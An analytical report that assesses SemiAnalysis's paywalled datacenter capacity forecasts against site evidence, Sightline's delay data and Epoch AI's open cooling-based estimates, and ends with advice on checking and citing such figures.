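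Two longer-range predictions in the same article cannot be checked yet. Patel and colleagues expected datacenters to use 4.5% of the world's electricity generation by 2030, while the IEA currently projects about 3%. They also wrote that US critical IT capacity would need to triple between 2023 and 2027. Tripling the 24.6 GW that Epoch took from SemiAnalysis for North America would give about 74 GW. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) forecasts roughly 95 GW of US capacity at the end of 2027, which would be 68 to 79 GW of critical IT power if Goldman means facility power. That range includes 74 GW, which is encouraging, but Goldman's figure is also a forecast.

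### Calls about particular sites

In their June 2026 article, Knuhtsen and colleagues cite several predictions about individual sites as evidence of the model's accuracy. One concerns a campus in Denton, Texas, that Core Scientific was developing for the GPU cloud company CoreWeave. Core Scientific had told investors it would deliver 250 MW by the end of 2025, and had already disclosed delays from permitting, weather and construction. A satellite image from October 29, 2025 showed several buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis warned its clients of further delay before CoreWeave announced its third-quarter results. The warning was useful to investors, but it came about two months before the deadline, when a building with no cooling had little chance of opening on time. It is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts made a year or more ahead.

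The call on Nebius, another GPU cloud company, is closer to a measurement than a forecast, because the article documents a construction delay well but gives no dated prediction from before the delay began. In March 2025 DataOne, the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus, promised 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year. Late deliveries from suppliers held up the first building, and fitting its cooling and electrical equipment took far longer than putting up the shell. SemiAnalysis put the campus's energized capacity in mid-December at only about 25 MW and estimated that the full 50 MW building was complete in January or February 2026.

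The riskiest forecast concerns a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, that STACK Infrastructure is developing for Oracle. SemiAnalysis moved its forecast of the site's first power to 2029, while Oracle told investors on June 10, 2026 that customer delivery would come in the first half of 2027. In March, SemiAnalysis had warned clients of a delay because the site's two gas power plants lacked final air permits. The permit applications listed annual nitrogen oxide emissions for each plant just under the 250-ton threshold for a major source, but the state's environment department found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons.

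Oracle withdrew the turbine applications on April 27 and proposed fuel cells instead, which still needed a new gas pipeline. New Mexico's State Land Office had already refused the pipeline a route across state land, and in May the federal regulator opened a full review of alternative routes. Knuhtsen and colleagues published the 2029 date, with their reasons, well before the outcome was known and against the company's guidance. It is too early to score the prediction, but it will have been clearly wrong if Oracle delivers in early 2027. They also say they identified the permitting problem "months before" the fuel cell supplier stepped in, although any date in March is less than two months before the April 27 filing.

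Knuhtsen and colleagues also write that they "successfully predicted" CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026, which they note is exactly the company's guidance. That date hasn't arrived, so the forecast has only been shown to match the guidance. Matching it would be a modest achievement if SemiAnalysis made the forecast before CoreWeave issued the guidance, but the article doesn't give the forecast's date.

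These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because SemiAnalysis chose them. Knuhtsen and colleagues say they flagged many other delays, some of which have happened and many of which haven't yet. Goldman Sachs finds that only about 72% of datacenters due to open within four quarters have historically opened on time. Someone who picked 20 such sites at random and predicted a delay at each would therefore be right about five or six times, so an article could list several successes even if the predictions were no better than chance. Measuring skill would require all of SemiAnalysis's predictions, including the delays that never happened, and a list of the delays it missed.

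### The dispute over delays in 2026

Sightline Climate, a research firm that tracks energy and infrastructure projects, concluded early in 2026 that 30% to 50% of the large datacenter capacity due that year would be late. After Bloomberg used Sightline's data in April, other outlets turned the finding into a claim that half of US datacenters faced delay or cancellation. SemiAnalysis replied in June that its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed over six months by only about 1% for datacenters that hyperscalers build themselves and less than 5% for colocation.

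The two sides counted different things. Sightline Climate (2026) tracks 777 datacenters larger than 50 MW, all announced since 2024, and compares their planned opening dates with construction, permitting and grid-connection milestones. It found that roughly 140 projects worldwide, totaling at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. About 5 GW of that was under construction and 11 GW had only been announced. The 12 GW figure that SemiAnalysis criticizes is the US part of Sightline's data, as reported by Bloomberg. The same 5 GW under construction appears with both totals because most of it is in the United States, according to Latitude Media (2026).

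Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that Sightline knew of nine cancellations and expected most of the affected projects to open late, so "canceled" was not a fair summary. Sightline also predicted less delay than its construction data implied. If typical build times are 12 to 18 months, as Sightline says, almost none of the 11 GW without construction should open in 2026, and nearly 70% of the total would slip. Sightline predicted that 30% to 50% would slip, which allowed for 3 to 6 GW of that capacity to open in 2026.

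SemiAnalysis has a good case that Sightline's data are incomplete. The data would exclude a hyperscale building that was announced in 2023 or never announced at all. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW coming online worldwide in 2025, while Goldman Sachs counts 8.5 GW in the United States alone. *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) gives a BloombergNEF estimate that more than 23 GW was under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States.

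But BloombergNEF's total includes buildings due in any year, while Sightline's 5 GW covers only the projects on its 2026 list that are under construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues make a similar comparison when they say that two hyperscalers alone have more than 5 GW under construction. Some of that capacity may be due in 2027 or later, so the comparison doesn't prove that Sightline's figure is "off by multiples".

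SemiAnalysis is less fair about Sightline's method. It attributes the delay claims to "vibe-coded" forecasts that AI tools assemble from unchecked press releases. Sightline uses AI to gather information, but says its research team curates the results. It also didn't take developers' dates at face value, since its main conclusion was that many were wrong. Sightline's Olivia Wang explained her reasoning to Latitude Media before SemiAnalysis's article appeared. She said that 26% of the 110 projects due in 2025 had slipped, even though developers had planned them before the current shortages of labor and equipment. (Sightline's announcement gives the 26% as a share of capacity rather than of projects.) She also said delays were worst among smaller and newer developers, which is SemiAnalysis's view too.

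Goldman Sachs, using a separate dataset by the research firm Aterio, expects about 60% of US capacity scheduled for the next year to open on time, and about 50% over the next two years. Goldman describes 13.6 GW of additions in 2026 as "scheduled", but this figure seems to be already discounted for delays, because it roughly equals the 2.2 GW that opened in the first quarter plus the 11.5 GW that Goldman expects in the rest of the year. The undiscounted schedule would then be about 21 GW. Even after allowing for delays, Goldman expects more US capacity to open in 2026 than the 12 GW scheduled in Sightline's data.

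Sightline was right that developers' schedules are unreliable, and SemiAnalysis was right that much more is under way than Sightline's list contains. A 40% shortfall against developers' dates is also consistent with a 1% revision to SemiAnalysis's forecast, because SemiAnalysis had already placed speculative projects in 2028 or later.

### Stability and accuracy

The small revisions are still poor evidence that SemiAnalysis's forecast is right, because a forecast can change very little and still be far from the outcome. In a hypothetical example, if a firm predicted 20 GW in December and 20.2 GW in June, but only 16 GW existed at the end of the year, its forecast would have changed by 1% and been about 25% too high both times.

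A forecast might stay the same because the evidence keeps confirming it, or because the forecaster keeps making the same mistake, perhaps by assuming construction times that no longer apply. Revisions can also cancel out. If one 300 MW building slips into 2027 and another opens early, the total doesn't change, although both site forecasts were wrong. Some of the worst delays don't affect the total in question. Moving the New Mexico campus from 2027 to 2029, for example, doesn't change the figure for the end of 2026.

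The percentages may also understate the size of the revisions. "Year-end 2026" suggests total capacity on that date, most of which was already running when the year began. Goldman's figures imply about 44 GW of US capacity at the end of 2025 and 58 GW a year later. A 5% revision to 58 GW would be 2.9 GW, or about a fifth of the capacity added during the year. If SemiAnalysis calculated its percentages on total capacity, "less than 5%" for colocation could still mean a substantial change in the new capacity it expects to open.

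The forecast's stability is some evidence of its accuracy, since a 30% drop in six months would have meant that at least one version was badly wrong. SemiAnalysis can make a stronger case once the year is over by publishing its December 2025 and June 2026 forecasts next to the capacity that opened.

### SpaceX and 10 GW by the end of 2027

On August 7, 2026, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues published a much bolder forecast, that SpaceX was on track to build about 10 GW of datacenters by the end of 2027. They expected it to have 2 GW at the end of 2026, so it would need to add 8 GW in a year. That is the top of the 6 to 8 GW range that Elon Musk called a conservative aim, though he also said the number could be well above 10 GW. The article isn't entirely consistent about the target, since elsewhere it discusses building more than 10 GW during 2027 alone, which would bring the total to at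 least 12 GW. It also doesn't specify whether these gigawatts are critical IT power or facility power.

The main argument is SpaceX's speed. The article credits SpaceX with building the 300 MW Colossus 1 in 122 days and 200 MW at Colossus 2 in six months. Construction of a newer building, MiniHard, began in March 2026, and the building was likely to reach 450 to 500 MW in about five months. Ostrovsky also gives 122 days for Colossus 1, but for 140 MW. SemiAnalysis says it has evaluated every suitable site and knows what gas generation equipment is available each quarter, but only subscribers can see its lists of sites and equipment.

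This record makes fast construction of a single site believable. Adding 8 GW would take 16 to 18 buildings the size of MiniHard, in places where SpaceX can get land, permits and gas. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues concede that building at this scale "will be a different story". Power may be the hardest part. The IEA estimates that datacenters relying on their own gas plants need 30% to 70% more generating capacity than their demand. For 8 GW, that means 10 to 14 GW of equipment, while the agency expects 15 to 27 GW of onsite gas to power datacenters industry-wide by 2030.

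The financing also looks tighter than the article suggests. At its figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 8 GW would cost $400 billion. The article predicts that Nvidia will help with financing and that customers will pay $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year, enough to recover the cost in less than a year. At those prices, recovering the cost would actually take 12 to 20 months, before counting any operating costs.

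Progress since August is consistent with the 2 GW expected for the end of 2026 but is weak evidence about 2027. Epoch AI's database, updated on November 23, puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW of IT power, the most of any known AI datacenter. Adding SemiAnalysis's 300 MW for Colossus 1 gives about 1.5 GW. If SemiAnalysis meant facility power, Epoch's default PUE of 1.4 would raise Colossus 2 to 1.7 GW and the total to about 2 GW. Better evidence about 2027 will come when SpaceX breaks ground elsewhere. If it still needs at least five months to construct a large new building, the last ones that could count toward the 10 GW should be visible in satellite images by about the end of July 2027.

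## What a paywalled source leaves unchecked

Anyone with satellite images can check the SpaceX forecast, but outsiders can't check most of the figures in the Datacenter Industry Model because they never become public. SemiAnalysis licenses the model to institutions as an Excel workbook and an online dashboard, and quotes a price only on request. Customers also get a year of quarterly updates, an archive of research notes and webinars, and calls with the analysts. The annual newsletter subscription doesn't include the model, so its subscribers see only excerpts.

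### Reproducing a figure

Outsiders can't reproduce a published total without the site-level values. A customer who saved every quarterly workbook could see how the forecast for a site had changed, but everyone else depends on SemiAnalysis's own account of its revisions, such as the small percentages it cited in the dispute with Sightline. If SemiAnalysis corrects an old figure in a later workbook, forecasters who copied the original from a free article may never find out.

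SemiAnalysis relies on publicly available evidence, so a skeptic can still investigate a single site without a license. The Federation of American Scientists did this for datacenters in Memphis and in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, and found that company announcements didn't always match the activity visible from above.

Rebuilding a total is much harder. Commercial satellite images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation. One square kilometer at each of 6,000 sites would cost at least $90,000 for a single date, and the cheapest images may be too coarse to count cooling units. Public records also contain little about tenants. Epoch AI notes that AI companies' deals to rent computing from hyperscalers often keep the use of a particular site secret. The reply therefore works fairly well for a building's size and construction date, but poorly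 for SemiAnalysis's figures on who uses it.

### Clients and conflicts of interest

SemiAnalysis markets the model to hyperscalers and AI clouds studying their competitors, to chip and equipment vendors planning their supply, and to investors choosing among datacenter, power and equipment companies. The model therefore estimates the capacity of some potential customers, and others can profit from trading on those estimates.

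The firm has rules on conflicts of interest. According to SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, it isn't a member of FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, but has adopted research practices that it considers up to FINRA's standards. It monitors employees' personal accounts and restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, and in any others featured prominently in its articles. It also trains employees to handle inside information that could move a share price. According to a second version of the page, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices*, every employee trade also needs advance approval.

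SemiAnalysis's rules require a qualified supervisory analyst to review research for institutional investors before publication, but they exempt the newsletter, where most public forecasters get their numbers. The rules mainly cover employees' trading and communications. They don't specify what happens when a client disputes an estimate of its own capacity, or how the firm separates its research from investment products that carry its name.

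Such products are new. In mid-2026, Tema ETFs announced an exclusive partnership with SemiAnalysis to launch exchange-traded funds that invest in semiconductor companies. Pipeline Road's *SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I, LP Files SEC Notice* (2026) reports that a fund bearing the firm's name submitted a filing on July 29, claiming exemptions that private funds use. 董's *本轮AI牛市两大“网红”合并！SemiAnalysis收购Citrini*, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that SemiAnalysis bought Citrini Research, an investment research firm with about 260,000 newsletter subscribers, in September.

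Critics have accused SemiAnalysis of being both player and referee over one of these ventures, its partnership with Tema, according to TechNews' *先唱衰 CPO 再推 ETF 撈底？* (2026). In early June the firm had predicted that mass production of co-packaged optics, which puts optical data links beside the chip, would slip to 2028 or 2029. Shares in optical companies fell in Taiwan and the United States, and the partnership followed at the end of the month. The timing explains the suspicion but doesn't show that SemiAnalysis slanted the report, and the dispute did not concern datacenter capacity.

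Some anecdotal evidence also suggests that SemiAnalysis is independent enough to displease large companies. In The Information's *How Dylan Patel and SemiAnalysis Grabbed Sway in Silicon Valley*, Patel recalls publishing a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips several days after Nvidia's chief executive praised the firm on stage. SemiAnalysis also publicly contradicted Oracle's schedule for its New Mexico campus. None of this evidence suggests that a client has influenced a datacenter figure.

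Clients with inside knowledge probably do correct some of the model's mistakes, but unevenly, and outsiders can't see which sites' estimates have improved. Investors have the strongest reason to point out mistakes, because they lose money on a wrong number whether it is too high or too low. A hyperscaler knows its own capacity exactly, but it may be happy for competitors to underestimate it. Its true capacity may also be inside information that its employees can't pass to a firm with investor clients.

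For public forecasters, the more certain drawback of this business model is that they get information late. SemiAnalysis warned clients about the Denton campus in late 2025 and the New Mexico campus in March 2026, but didn't publish the free article describing both warnings until June.

### Excerpts chosen by the seller

SemiAnalysis decides which figures to publish, and its free articles also advertise the paid product. The selection can mislead readers even if every figure is the firm's honest best estimate. Suppose it tends to publish the estimates that differ most from what others believe. Some of those will differ because SemiAnalysis knows something others don't, and some because it made a mistake. The published figures would then contain larger errors, on average, than the rest of the workbook. Outsiders can't tell whether this effect exists, or how strong it is, without seeing the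 unremarkable figures too.

The need for subscription income is a good reason to charge for the current edition, but it doesn't make any particular excerpt more accurate. Defenders of the paywall usually say this income pays for the analysts and images needed to follow thousands of sites, and without customers there would probably be no excerpts to cite. SemiAnalysis could let outsiders score its forecasts by releasing editions that are two or three years old. This would probably cost it few sales.

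### Epoch AI's open database

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that lets anyone reuse its data if they credit it, although it also sells custom research and advisory services. Its datacenter database began in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. By December 3, 2026, Epoch estimated that the database covered 46% of that capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

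Epoch publishes the formula it uses to estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Epoch estimates each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans, using relationships it found in the specifications of hundreds of products. The cooling capacity must then be divided by a factor to estimate IT power, because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting.

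Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, at a Google building in Omaha and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit listed the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Dividing Epoch's estimate by a cooling overhead of 1.1, chosen here only for illustration, would give 191 MW of IT power. Multiplying that by 1.2, Epoch's default ratio of peak facility power to IT power for hyperscalers, gives about 230 MW of facility power.

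The method can fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin, they used the formula for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers. This error was noticeable because it was so large, but a similar mistake that inflated an estimate by 30% would have been much easier to miss.

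Epoch reports that about 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which means 71 to 140 MW for an estimate of 100 MW. Where Epoch had another reference value, such as an estimate from the number of chips, the cooling model's results were 77% to 118% of it. But Epoch had adjusted the model using that reference data, so the model would probably be somewhat less accurate on new sites.

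More evidence can narrow the range. Epoch had six estimates of facility power per building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, some based on reported power capacity and others on Epoch's own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The highest estimate is 29% above that. At a PUE of 1.4, 147 MW of facility power corresponds to about 105 MW of critical IT power, which is the number to compare with SemiAnalysis's.

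Because Epoch's old forecasts remain public, outsiders can also score them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites that would probably reach 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2026. A later snapshot of Epoch's database, apparently from autumn 2026, gives these results:

- Amazon's New Carlisle site, at 1,037 MW of IT power, and SpaceX's Colossus 2, at 946 MW, had passed 1 GW once overhead is included.
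- Abilene, at 824 MW, had also passed it if overhead was at least 22%.
- Microsoft's Fayetteville site, which Epoch had called borderline and now seems to list as Fairwater Atlanta, was at 636 MW. It would fall short even with 50% overhead.
- Meta's Prometheus was not among the five largest sites, so it had less than 473 MW, unless Epoch now counts its buildings as several sites.

Three of the five had probably reached 1 GW, while the other two appear to have been months late. The comparison relies on Epoch's own estimates of current capacity, so it is a better test of the forecasts than of the measurements.

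### What each source does better

| | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 6,000 facilities, AI and non-AI | 99 AI sites in November 2026 |
| Smaller sites | Included | Many under 100 MW are missing |
| Leases and users | Estimated for each megawatt | Often unknown |
| Forecasts | To 2032 | Usually two to three years ahead |
| Evidence | Mostly for customers | Public methods, with sources and images |
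| Stated error | None published | 80% of IT power estimates within a factor of 1.4 |
| Reuse | By license | Free with credit |

The better source depends on the question. A forecast of total electricity demand has to include ordinary cloud datacenters and small sites, which only SemiAnalysis tries to count individually. Epoch is the better starting point for estimating when a particular AI campus will reach 1 GW, because readers can inspect its evidence. SemiAnalysis's biggest advantage is its information on leases and users, but outsiders are least able to verify those figures.

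### Checking and citing a SemiAnalysis figure

A forecaster without a license can often check whether a SemiAnalysis figure is plausible. For a single site, the forecaster should compare it with Epoch's estimate for the same date and in the same unit. Suppose an article put Abilene at 1,150 MW in autumn 2026. Epoch estimates 824 MW of IT power, so this invented figure would be 40% higher. If the article meant facility power, the two sources would agree almost exactly, because 824 MW multiplied by a PUE of 1.4 is 1,154 MW. If it meant IT power, the figure would be at the edge of Epoch's error range, and the forecaster should look for another explanation, such as buildings that aren't yet running.

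The sum of Epoch's sites at that date is a rough minimum for a worldwide AI total. Chip sales provide a second comparison. Epoch assumes chips enter service about one quarter after sale, so capacity at the end of March 2026 should roughly match chips sold by the end of 2025. Epoch's estimate for those chips is equivalent to 21 to 25 GW of critical IT power. If SemiAnalysis reported 28 GW for March, the excess might come from finished halls waiting for chips or a broader definition of an AI datacenter, but a figure of 50 GW would be much harder to explain.

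The two checks aren't fully independent. Epoch derives its estimate of xAI's chips from its analysis of xAI's datacenters, and its Amazon estimates draw partly on datacenter evidence. Epoch also uses analysts' coverage, which could include SemiAnalysis's, so a forecaster should read the notes behind an estimate before treating it as separate confirmation. Epoch is most confident about its sales figures for Nvidia, which start from the company's reported revenue, and least confident about those for Amazon's Trainium chips.

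Some figures can't be checked this way. Worldwide chip sales don't show which country the chips went to, and Epoch's sites can't be used to check a total for non-AI datacenters. A reader can check the starting value of a 2030 forecast and work out the implied growth rate, but can't confirm the forecast itself.

Anyone who cites a SemiAnalysis figure should record:

- **Date:** when SemiAnalysis published the figure and the date it refers to.
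- **Region:** for example, the United States, North America or the world.
- **Unit:** critical IT power, facility power or average consumption.
- **Status:** observed or forecast, and whether a forecast counts buildings or the power that expected chips would need.
- **Origin:** a free article or the paid model, including the edition if it was the paid model.

A complete citation can fit in one sentence, such as "In a free article in March 2024, SemiAnalysis forecast that AI chips would need about 40 GW of critical IT power worldwide by 2026." If a citation of the paid model names the edition, other customers can look up the same value, though the public can't.

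Open figures also need dates. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) includes an access date in its suggested citation for Epoch's chip data. The same practice would help with Epoch's datacenter data, where the figure for Colossus 2 rose from 946 MW in the snapshot to 1,246 MW in the November 23 update.
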